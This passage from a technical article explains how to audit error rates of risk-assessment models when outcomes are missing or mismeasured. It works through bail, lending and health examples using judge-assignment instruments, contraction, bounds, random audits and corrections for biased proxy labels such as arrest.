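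The choice of benchmark matters too. Diabetes is one of many conditions that doctors consider, and a recorded factor with a stronger influence on treatment would have given a benchmark above 1.11. Patients must also start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, so how long someone waited before calling a doctor could affect treatment far more than diabetes does. An auditor can make it harder to choose a benchmark selectively by computing one for every recorded covariate, and for groups of them, and publishing all the results.

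The more serious problem is that hidden factors can be stronger than recorded ones. Benchmarking is reasonable in medicine because researchers often know which risk factors matter and collect those first. It is less reasonable for bail, since courts hold hearings partly because a judge may learn something that isn't in the file, and that information could influence the judge more than any recorded covariate. I would therefore trust the benchmark more for the outpatient data than for court data.

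Reporting the breakdown level avoids choosing a single strength of confounding, since readers can compare it with whatever strength they find believable. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies this idea in a pass-or-fail audit. The audit measures forbidden causal effects of a protected attribute, not cFPR or cFNR. It sets a compliance threshold of 0.05 and recalculates the result for confounding strengths from 0 to 1.5. In one test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above the threshold throughout, so the verdict of non-compliance stood. Testing a range of strengths guards against an auditor picking a convenient value, but someone still has to choose where the range ends. To interpret the verdict, a regulator would need to know what a strength of 1.5 means for the decisions in question and why stronger confounding is unlikely.

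## Can random assignment or random checks supply the missing outcomes?

A limit on hidden confounding depends on an opinion about how much detainees differ from released defendants. Some courts provide evidence on this because they assign cases to judges roughly at random and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose three judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. Misconduct here means a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

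| | Strict judge | Middle judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 (60%) | 750 (75%) | 900 (90%) |
| Misconduct among those released | 90 (15%) | 135 (18%) | 189 (21%) |

Random assignment makes the three caseloads alike in every respect apart from chance differences, including courtroom behavior that no file records. The strict judge's 400 detainees therefore resemble many of the people the lenient judge released. The lenient judge released 300 more defendants than the strict one and saw 99 more cases of misconduct. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, 33% of the additional people engaged in misconduct, compared with 15% of the strict judge's releases. We can therefore tell without covariates that the strict judge's detainees were riskier than the people that judge released.

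Economists call the judge an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues list other instruments that researchers have used, such as the day of the week a patient reaches the hospital and the timing of changes in state banking rules.

### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction* for comparing a model with human judges. It uses only outcomes that the court has recorded. With the three invented judges, it works as follows:

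1. Take the 1,000 cases of the lenient judge, who released 900 people.
2. Rank those 900 people by the model's risk score.
3. Choose a stricter judge to compare with, here the middle judge, who released 750. Move the 150 people with the highest scores from "released" to "detained", so that 750 remain.
4. Count the misconduct among the 750 and divide by the full caseload of 1,000. This is the *failure rate*.

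Suppose 75 of the 150 people engaged in misconduct. That leaves 114 cases of misconduct, a failure rate of 11.4%. The middle judge released the same number of people from an equivalent caseload and had a failure rate of 13.5%, so the model was better at selecting whom to detain.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to New York City in their 2018 bail study, with failure to appear in court as the outcome. They sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the model had picked the additional detainees, jailing 2.8 points more would have achieved the same reduction, and jailing 6.6 points more would have cut failures by 20.1%. The study's best-known estimates are larger, at 24.7% fewer failures with no more jailing, or 41.9% less jailing with no more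 failures. But those involve releasing people whom judges had detained, so they depend on predicted outcomes for detainees. Contraction doesn't need these predictions because it only moves people from release to detention.

For the same reason, contraction doesn't give an error rate. The failure rate is the share of all defendants whom the rule releases and who then engage in misconduct. To turn it into a cFNR, an auditor has to divide by the share who would engage in misconduct if everyone were released, including the lenient judge's 100 detainees. Depending on how many of those 100 would engage in misconduct, the cFNR in the example could be anywhere from 114/289 (39%) to 114/189 (60%), and the cFPR anywhere from 11% to 22%.

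Two groups can have the same failure rate but different cFNRs. If a rule has a failure rate of 10% in both groups, but 20% of one group and 40% of the other would engage in misconduct if released, the cFNRs are 50% and 25%.

Contraction also keeps everyone the lenient judge detained in jail, even those the model considers safe. It therefore tests the model's detentions added to the lenient judge's, which is the same as testing the model alone only if the model would have jailed those people too. Rambachan and colleagues describe the result as a single point in the range of failure rates consistent with the data.

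### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one randomly assigned judge released everybody, the misconduct rate in that judge's caseload would be the whole population's risk. No such judge exists, but the pattern across real judges may suggest what that rate would be. In the invented court, each 15-point increase in the release rate adds 3 points to the misconduct rate among those released. A straight line through the misconduct rates of 15%, 18% and 21% reaches 23% at a release rate of 100%.

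The line implies a misconduct rate for the people whom even the lenient judge detained. The middle judge made a net 150 more releases than the strict judge, which added 45 cases of misconduct, or 30%. The lenient judge made a net 150 more than the middle judge, which added 54 cases, or 36%. For the total to reach 230, the last 100 people would have to add 41 cases, a rate of 41%, which continues the trend. But these 100 may be the people every judge considers most risky. If 70 of them would engage in misconduct, the true risk is 25.9%.

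Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, showed how to get a model's error rates for each group from two such extrapolations. Let $\mu_a$ be the share of group a that would have the adverse outcome under the baseline decision, and let $\rho_a = P(S=0, Y^0=1 \mid A=a)$ be the share that would have it and that the model does not flag. Then:

$$\text{cFNR} = \frac{\rho_a}{\mu_a}, \qquad \text{cFPR} = 1-\frac{P(S=0 \mid A=a)-\rho_a}{1-\mu_a}$$

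The share of the group without a flag is on record. The auditor estimates $\rho_a$ the same way as $\mu_a$, by calculating for each judge the share of released defendants who had no flag and engaged in misconduct.

Suppose all the defendants in the invented court belong to one group, the model flags 40% of them, and those shares are 7.4%, 7.7% and 8.0% for the three judges. A straight line through these shares reaches 8.2% at full release. The model would therefore miss 82 of the 230 people per 1,000 who would engage in misconduct, a cFNR of 35.7%, and correctly flag the other 148. Since it flags 400 people per 1,000, it would wrongly flag 252 of the 770 who would not engage in misconduct, a cFPR of 32.7%.

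### Bail decisions in New York City

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used extrapolation to audit the judges themselves. They started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in the city between November 2008 and November 2013, and kept 595,186 cases involving white or Black defendants before 268 judges. A rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts, and defendants usually appear soon after arrest, so it is hard to choose the judge.

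Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and time period reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points. Part of the remaining gap could reflect a real difference in risk, so the researchers compared how often judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This compares error rates, with the judge's decision in place of the flag. The only missing quantity in such an audit is $\mu_a$, because released defendants' outcomes are always recorded.

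Among released defendants, 26.6% of white people and 33.2% of Black people engaged in misconduct. Using their preferred extrapolation, a flexible curve that gives more weight to the most lenient judges, the researchers estimated the risk among all defendants at 34.6% for white people and 43.6% for Black people. They then calculated the racial gap in release rates separately for people who would engage in misconduct and people who would not, and averaged the two gaps, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants. Judges released white defendants 4.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which accounted for 62% of the overall 6.8-point gap in release rates. An estimated 87% of judges showed this disparity, and it tended to be larger among stricter judges.

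The main result would hold even with a large error in the extrapolation. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the average disparity would disappear only if the risk for Black defendants were 51.6% rather than the estimated 43.6%.

### A bail model in the same courts

For their study of algorithms, Arnold and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on released defendants in the same dataset, without giving it race, ethnicity or gender. They set the threshold so that the model recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap was about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool had a gap of 6.7 points.

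They repeated the main calculation using only released defendants and found a gap 1.2 points smaller. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and they conclude that selective labels caused little bias in this setting. An auditor who used only these complete cases would have reached the same verdict.

The 7.9 points is an average over two kinds of people, but an audit of equalized odds requires a separate figure for each kind. The error rates below follow from the moments the paper reports for three ways of drawing the curve, together with the overall release rate and the raw gap.

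| Curve | cFNR, white | cFNR, Black | cFPR, white | cFPR, Black | Average release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 61% | 51% | 13% | 20% | 8.6 points |
| Quadratic | 67% | 41% | 16% | 14% | 8.0 points |
| Local linear (preferred) | 65% | 49% | 15% | 17% | 7.9 points |

The average gap hardly changes, but its components do. The gap in cFNR ranges from about 11 to 27 points, and the gap in cFPR changes sign. Some of this variation is sampling noise, since the quadratic estimates are imprecise. Under every curve, the model misses a larger share of white than Black defendants who would engage in misconduct. It is unclear whether it also wrongly flags a larger share of Black than white defendants who would not. Arnold and colleagues likewise found that the disparity among people who would not engage in misconduct was statistically significant only when the model's recommended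 release rate was relatively low.

### Building a model from corrected data

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; final version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, June 2025) uses the same extrapolation to produce the data for training a model. The researchers first built a conventional linear score from 12 characteristics, such as prior convictions and the type of charge, using released defendants only. Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

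The bias came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and a conviction raised the model's risk score. The researchers estimated the corresponding racial difference in every input, subtracted it, and fitted a new score to the adjusted inputs. This makes the average score equal for Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

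The new score was also more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional score's 0.24. This gain came from correcting for selection rather than from removing the racial difference, since the correction alone cut the error by about 12.5% and left the racial difference nearly unchanged. When the researchers removed the difference using data on released defendants only, the difference that remained in the full population was small and statistically insignificant. An agency without randomly assigned decision-makers might therefore still be able to reduce the disparity, though one city's data can't show that this would work elsewhere.

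Other researchers train models on this kind of variation without extrapolating to full release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrument, because a person who has no label under one decision-maker might have had one under another.

### Bounds that don't need a curve

An auditor who distrusts the curve can use the judges to calculate bounds. The lenient judge's caseload is a random sample of all defendants, and only 100 of its 1,000 outcomes are missing. At least 189 people would engage in misconduct if released, and at most 289. Writing Z for the judge, the general formula is

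$$\max_z P(D=0,Y=1 \mid A=a,Z=z) \;\le\; \mu_a \;\le\; \min_z \big[P(D=0,Y=1 \mid A=a,Z=z)+P(D=1 \mid A=a,Z=z)\big]$$

The strict judge's cases give a range of 9% to 49%, the middle judge's 13.5% to 38.5%, and the lenient judge's 18.9% to 28.9%. Since all three caseloads have the same underlying risk, the true value must lie in all three ranges, and here the lenient judge's range lies inside the other two. Pooling the 3,000 cases and ignoring who decided them would give a wider range of 13.8% to 38.8%.

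The worst-case formulas for error rates also work on the lenient judge's cases alone. Suppose this judge detained 70 flagged people and 30 unflagged people. The cFPR is then between 28.7% and 36.2%, and the cFNR is between 27.8% and 46.6%. The extrapolated values, 32.7% for the cFPR and 35.7% for the cFNR, are within those ranges, as they must be.

Rambachan and colleagues let these bounds vary with each person's covariates, which can make them more informative. They replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations because their estimators can't handle the abrupt switch when a different judge sets the bound. An auditor who searches hundreds of judges for the tightest bounds will also tend to pick judges whose numbers are extreme by chance, so the bounds will look tighter than they should.

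In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that the records alone could only place the risk between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants. When they used judges with a release rate of 80%, the disparity in release between comparable defendants was between 2 and 9 percentage points, and at a release rate of 90% it was between 4 and 7 points. Both ranges are above zero, so the finding that judges treated comparable defendants differently doesn't depend on fitting a curve, although the estimated size of the disparity does.

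### What can go wrong with judge designs?

All of these methods need *random assignment*, at least among cases heard in the same court at the same time. Judges can ask for particular shifts, so Arnold and colleagues compared only cases from the same courtroom and period. They tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was. The joint tests gave p-values of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. Neither rejects random assignment, though the second is not far from the usual cutoff.

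That comparison also assumes that courtroom and time shift all judges' release rates in a similar way. The study relies on this assumption to adjust the rates, and some of the adjusted rates above 90% belong to judges who released fewer people but worked in courtrooms with riskier defendants. The results were similar when the researchers relaxed this assumption by borough. When they also let judges' behavior change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero disparity.

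The *exclusion restriction* requires that the judge affect misconduct only through the release decision. A judge who sets a high cash bail might violate it, since a defendant with money at stake has more reason to return to court. No test can settle whether the restriction holds, but Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no independent effect of the bail amount. They also recalculated their results counting only release without bail as release, and disparate treatment of comparable defendants still explained 55% of the gap.

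The functional form matters only for extrapolation. To test their extrapolation, the researchers predicted every defendant's risk from recorded characteristics, extrapolated the average prediction from released defendants to all defendants, and compared the result with the actual average prediction. The 95% confidence interval contained the actual average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, but the test covers only recorded characteristics, and the method is meant to handle unrecorded ones.

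Many other judge studies also assume *monotonicity*, which means that a lenient judge releases everyone whom a stricter judge would release. Rambachan and colleagues call this particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision-makers. For example, one judge may be harsher on drug charges and another on violence. Some researchers use a weaker version, *average monotonicity*, which requires roughly that more lenient judges be more likely, on average, to release each defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) analyzes how even this can fail when judges differ in their preferences, prior beliefs and interpretation of evidence.

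Neither the bounds nor the extrapolation to full release requires monotonicity. However, the extrapolation can be wrong if leniency is related to skill in a way the curve doesn't capture. If the most lenient judges are also unusually good at spotting dangerous people, the people they release will commit little misconduct, the curve will flatten, and the auditor will underestimate the population's risk.

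Judge designs are cheap and impose no new burden, since the randomness already exists. But they require records of who decided each case, many decisions per judge, and some judges who almost always choose the baseline. A bank that applies one automated cutoff to everybody has no comparable source of random variation.

### Random inspections

An institution can also create the randomness itself. If it picks people at random and finds out $Y^0$ for all of them, the ordinary false positive and false negative rates in that sample estimate the cFPR and cFNR. This method requires no curve, outcome model or list of covariates.

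Tax authorities do this with random audits. Each year the US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of returns, in addition to those it selects on suspicion. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used these audits and estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't use race to select returns. The agency doesn't record race either, so the researchers had to infer it statistically. Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

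Because the random audits also covered returns that didn't look suspicious, Elzayn and colleagues could simulate other ways of selecting which claimants of the credit to audit. Selecting returns to maximize the underreported tax detected would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Selecting them to minimize the share of audits that found no error, or to target wrongly claimed credits instead of total underreporting, tended to raise their audit rate. The disparity therefore resulted partly from what the agency was trying to find.

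Random inspection could also supply the missing false positive rate for the UK benefits model. However, it would subject honest people to investigation without any individual reason. That is easier to justify for a short document check than for a long audit that suspends their benefits until it ends.

The sample has to be fairly large, particularly for the cFNR. To estimate a cFNR of about 30% to within 3 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 900 people in the group who have the adverse outcome. That means inspecting 9,000 people at random if 10% of the group has the outcome, or 45,000 if 2% does. The auditor can reduce this number by inspecting suspicious cases at a higher, known rate and weighting the results.

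### Random approvals and releases

A lender would randomize approvals instead of inspections. It already has outcomes for the people it approves, so it can limit the experiment to applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a bank approves 500 of 10,000 such applicants at random. Each applicant has a 5% chance of approval, so each approved applicant counts 20 times in the audit. Random approval restores positivity, and unconfoundedness holds by design as long as the applicants accept the loans. The auditor knows the propensity score exactly, so the doubly robust estimator remains consistent even if the outcome model is wrong.

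The weights make the estimates less precise. The experiment also costs money, but the bank can easily forecast how much. If 20% of the 500 borrowers default and the bank loses $3,000 on each, the experiment costs $300,000 before any profit from the 400 who repay. The bank could spend less by approving more applicants just below its cutoff and very few of the riskiest, but it would then learn least about the riskiest applicants, whom it already knows least about. An objection that is harder to answer is that a default can damage a borrower's credit for years. However, most of the borrowers in this example can repay their loans, which they would not otherwise have been offered.

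In bail decisions, randomly releasing people whom a judge wanted to detain would put possible victims at risk without their consent. Few courts would do this for defendants facing serious violent charges, so the positivity problem would remain for them. A court could more plausibly randomize release in cases that judges consider borderline, but this would reveal error rates only for those cases.

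The missing outcomes are even harder to obtain in child welfare. To learn $Y^0$ for the families it normally investigates, a county would have to leave some of them uninvestigated, including some whose children it believes are in danger. Investigating a random sample of the calls it normally screens out would not reveal $Y^0$.

### Randomizing whether the judge sees the score

Courts have been willing to take the less drastic step of randomizing whether a judge receives a risk assessment for a case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports on such a trial in Dane County, where the judge still made every decision. The researchers found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did afterward. They also found suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions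 for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky, with little effect on racial differences.

Such a trial does not randomize D. In both arms, the judge can detain people because of something that isn't in the file, so their outcomes are still missing for reasons that may be related to risk. The trial can nevertheless show whether the score changes the number of mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each arm:

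| | Released | Misconduct among them | No misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Judge with the score | 740 | 140 | 600 |

Randomization gives the two arms the same number of harmless people, apart from chance. With the score, the judge released 40 more of them, and so must have wrongly detained 40 fewer. The number of people who engaged in misconduct after release was the same in both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Dane County and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

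But the auditor still can't calculate the judge's cFPR in either arm, because the total number of harmless people is unknown. If it is 700, the score reduced the judge's cFPR from 20% to 14%, and if it is 800, from 30% to 25%. The model's own cFPR and cFNR are equally uncertain, because they depend on the missing outcomes of people the judge detained with or without the score. The auditor could use the trial as an instrument to bound those rates, but a score that barely changes the judge's decisions reveals few new outcomes. In this example, the bounds would still have to allow for 260 missing outcomes per 1,000 cases, compared with 100 for the lenient judge.

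## What if the recorded outcome is itself a poor measure of what matters?

Suppose a court released every defendant and followed them all for two years. No outcomes would be missing, and jail stays would not have altered any. An audit could still get the error rates wrong, because the court's records would show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Statisticians call this problem *outcome measurement error* and the recorded substitute, here rearrest, a *proxy label*.

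This problem is separate from the ones that past decisions cause. Good covariates or random assignment can correct for an outcome that a decision hid or changed, but not for a crime that police never learn of. Even a perfect causal correction would recover only the rate of rearrest under release, which may not be the quantity that matters.

| Recorded outcome | What it stands for | Wrongly recorded as 1 | Wrongly recorded as 0 |
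|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | Offending | An innocent person is arrested | A crime goes unreported or unsolved |
| Re-referral to a hotline | Maltreatment | A caller is mistaken or malicious | Nobody reports the harm |
| High health spending | Serious health need | A fairly healthy patient gets costly care | A sick patient gets little care |

### A label with its own error rates

Let $Y^*$ be the true outcome and Y the recorded one. The label has a false positive rate, $\alpha = P(Y=1 \mid Y^*=0)$, and a false negative rate, $\beta = P(Y=0 \mid Y^*=1)$. The recorded rate is then

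$$P(Y=1) = (1-\beta)\,P(Y^*=1) + \alpha\,P(Y^*=0)$$

If 40% of defendants offend, and police arrest 80% of offenders and 5% of everyone else, the recorded rate is 32% plus 3%, or 35%. An auditor who knows α and β can work backward:

$$P(Y^*=1) = \frac{P(Y=1)-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

This requires α + β to be less than 1. At exactly 1, the label contains no information about the truth.

The same equations hold for outcomes under the baseline decision, so they show what happens to a counterfactual error rate. Let ρ be the share of people with a clean record who really had the adverse outcome. If recording errors are unrelated to the flag among people with the same true outcome, then

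$$\text{measured cFPR} = (1-\rho)\,\text{true cFPR} + \rho\,(1-\text{true cFNR})$$

The measured rate mixes wrong flags on harmless people with correct flags on people who were never caught.

### Equal behavior, unequal detection

In a hypothetical example, two groups behave identically. A court decides by coin toss whom to release, so the released defendants are a random sample and all three causal assumptions hold. Police arrest 80% of offenders in one group and 40% in the other, and never arrest an innocent person.

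| Per 1,000 released defendants | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Offended | 400 (300 flagged) | 400 (300 flagged) |
| Did not offend | 600 (120 flagged) | 600 (120 flagged) |
| Arrested | 320 (240 flagged) | 160 (120 flagged) |
| Not arrested | 680 (180 flagged) | 840 (300 flagged) |
| True cFPR | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Measured cFPR | 26.5% | 35.7% |
| cFNR, true and measured | 25.0% | 25.0% |

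The audit reports a gap of 9 percentage points where none exists, which makes the model look unfair to the *lightly* policed group. The model correctly flagged 180 offenders in that group whom the police missed, but the audit counts all of them as false positives.

The same distortion can hide a real disparity. If the model wrongly flagged 183 of the 600 harmless people in the heavily policed group instead of 120, the measured cFPR would be 35.7% in both groups. The model would pass the audit, although the true rate would be 30.5% in the heavily policed group and 20% in the other.

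A model trained on arrests could easily develop that fault. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that living in a heavily policed neighborhood is a valid predictor of arrest but a misleading sign of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulate a related case. Their model with more inputs always predicted arrest better than a simpler one, but under some settings it predicted crime worse, so testing the two against arrests would have picked the wrong model.

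The cFNR is still accurate in the example because police catch flagged and unflagged offenders equally often. If the model used neighborhood as an input and police patrolled some neighborhoods more, flagged offenders would be more likely to enter the data, and the model would seem to miss a smaller share of offenders than it does.

False positives in the label distort measurements most when the outcome is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeler wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the recorded violations are false. In an audit, such false positives inflate the measured cFNR. Suppose 2% of children suffer harm, and the records include every case but also wrongly list 2% of the other children. A model with a true cFNR of 25% and a true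 cFPR of 20% would have a measured cFNR of 52%.

### When a missing outcome becomes a wrong one

Some datasets record a missing outcome as if it had been observed, which turns missing data into measurement error. A hospital may record every untested patient as healthy, just as a court may record "no new arrest" for someone in jail. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) calls it *disparate censorship* when doctors test two groups at different rates. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) builds on this idea and treats the entry for untested patients as a proxy label. If the test is perfect, α is zero and β is the share of sick patients who were not tested.

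Equal testing rates don't guarantee equal β, because doctors could test the same share of both groups but be worse at identifying the sick patients in one of them. Different testing rates are less worrying if the extra untested patients are healthy.

When the file shows who was tested, the auditor should treat the outcomes of untested patients as missing, not as "healthy". That brings back the selection problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this problem can distort the predictions of a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. If doctors order tests using information that isn't in the ECG, then among tested patients, those whose ECG shows no sign of disease may be at higher risk, although this isn't true among untested patients. For arrests, the auditor can't even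 identify which outcomes to treat as missing, because no column in the file marks the offenders whom nobody investigated.

### Correcting both faults together

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, correct for past decisions and label errors together. They let the label's error rates depend on the decision, with one pair, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, under the baseline and another, $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$, under the intervention.

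Health spending can be a poor measure of medical need. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that chose patients for a special care program and found that it used cost as a proxy for need. Guerdan and colleagues reanalyzed the synthetic data released with that audit, treating chronic conditions as the true measure of need. Among patients outside the program, cost as a proxy for need had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 39%. Among the 452 enrollees, the rates were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision may have led to more spending on enrollees than on other patients with the same needs, but enrollment wasn't random, so the two groups could differ in other ways.

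The method trains a model on people who received the decision of interest, using inverse-probability weights. It also replaces the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, ℓ, with one that allows for bad labels. For a person with a recorded adverse outcome and a predicted risk f, the new penalty is

$$\tilde\ell(f,1) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\ell(f,1)-\beta\,\ell(f,0)}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

A corresponding formula applies to people with a recorded 0. Individual penalties can look odd, but on average they equal the penalties the model would have received on the true outcomes. This equality requires consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness, and α and β must be the same for everyone who receives a given decision.

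The paper corrects predicted risks, not cFPR or cFNR, but its error model also suggests a correction for an audit. The auditor replaces μ0 in the earlier formulas with

$$\mu_0^* = \frac{\mu_0-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0-\beta_0}$$

In the policing example, this gives a cFPR of 20% for both groups. The auditor needs only the baseline pair, but needs a separate one for each group, because using a single pair for everyone would assume that detection is equal across groups. The division also magnifies errors: the spending label's rates of 37% and 39% give a denominator of 0.24, so an error of one percentage point in μ0 becomes an error of about four points.

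### Where could α and β come from?

A validation study sometimes supplies the recorded outcome's two error rates. Otherwise, Guerdan and colleagues estimate them using two *anchors*, which are cases whose true risk is known. They need two because both rates are unknown.

- With a *minimum anchor*, some kind of person has no true risk, such as patients whom a very accurate test has cleared. Any adverse outcomes recorded for them are false, so the lowest recorded risk equals α.
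- With a *maximum anchor*, some kind of person is certain to have the outcome. The highest recorded risk then equals 1 − β.
- With a *base-rate anchor*, outside research supplies the average true risk, as studies of undiagnosed heart attacks do.

Any two of these are enough. For the lightly policed group, a minimum anchor might show that α is zero, and a crime survey might show that 40% offend. Since the recorded rate is 16%, β must be 1 − 16/40, or 60%.

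Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 60,000 people. The table shows each model's percent accuracy in predicting the true outcome under the baseline decision.

| What the model corrects for | α = 0, β = 0.4 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | α = 0.4, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 54 | 55 | 47 |
| Bad labels only | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| Past decisions only | 51 | 75 | 62 |
| Both, with α and β known | 74 | 73 | 75 |
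| Both, with α and β estimated | 69 | 67 | 65 |
| Trained on the true baseline outcome | 77 | 77 | 77 |

The joint correction came close to the ideal when the error rates were known. When they had to be estimated, it beat the model that corrected only for past decisions, but in only three of the five settings tested. The uncorrected labels did best when α and β were equal, because symmetric errors don't change which side of 50% a person's risk falls on. Symmetric errors still distort cFPR and cFNR, though, so an auditor can't ignore them.

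The researchers then took data from real experiments on public health insurance in Oregon and on job training, and deliberately flipped some of the labels. The joint correction estimated the programs' effects well when they supplied the true α and β, or when they combined the minimum and base-rate anchors. It did badly with the maximum anchor, because nobody was certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, the highest predicted risk without the program was about 85%, so an auditor relying on that anchor would have estimated β at 15% even if every label had been correct. Auditors using real proxies can't check an anchor this way, because they don't have the true outcome.

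### How well do arrests track offending?

Researchers have often treated arrest as a racially neutral measure of violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using crimes that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of offenses that led to an arrest.

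| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The true detection rates are lower than these arrest rates because victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

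For drug offenses and drunk driving, the difference is reversed. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses a national survey in which people report their own offenses and arrests. Among men who reported these offenses, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

The auditor's choice of outcome can therefore determine which group the false gap favors. If the policing example is representative, using violent rearrest would exaggerate the cFPR of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and using drug arrests would understate it. An audit that counts any rearrest would combine the two errors.

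Zilka and colleagues also estimated how much of the racial gap in risk scores researchers miss when they match people on arrest records. They took 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores that courts and probation services use. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of the same age, sex and arrest history. The researchers then divided arrests by survey-based arrest rates to estimate the undetected crimes, and assigned these to people at random, with more going to those with more arrests. When they matched people on total crimes instead of arrest history, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

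Those larger figures assume that people with an arrest record committed all of the estimated crimes. Estimating their share of those crimes from data instead made the gaps slightly smaller, and the gaps persisted under the other settings tried. The gap between Hispanic and white people didn't clearly grow, but the crime-victim survey had too few Hispanic cases to estimate separate arrest rates. All of these figures are gaps in scores between people with similar pasts, not error rates.

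### How much hidden offending would change the verdict?

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, avoid estimating detection. They ask what the error rates could be if a share h of a group reoffended without being caught. Assuming no false arrests, the true false positive rate within the group satisfies

$$\frac{P(S=1,Y=0)-h}{P(Y=0)-h} \;\le\; \text{FPR}^* \;\le\; \frac{P(S=1,Y=0)}{P(Y=0)-h}$$

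At the lower limit, the model flagged every hidden reoffender, and at the upper limit it flagged none.

They applied this to ProPublica's COMPAS data, assuming that arrest records were complete for Black defendants and that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. With ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for white defendants is then between 5% and 29%, still well below the 44.9% for Black defendants, so equal reoffending would not remove the disparity. If COMPAS flagged white reoffenders who weren't arrested as often as those who were, the rate is 16%, and the racial gap grows from 21 percentage points to 29. The two groups' false positive rates would be equal only if about 11% of Black defendants had also reoffended without being arrested, and COMPAS had flagged all of them but none of the white defendants who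 had done the same.

Conclusions about calibration are much more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race, but it would fail if just 20 more white defendants, all at one score level, had reoffended without being arrested. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a score that failed the test would pass if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

Label bias harms some models more than others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several standard datasets and found that it widened gaps in equalized odds most where a person's other features revealed their group. In the COMPAS data, even the largest amount of added bias made no significant difference.

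### What can an audit claim when α and β are unknown?

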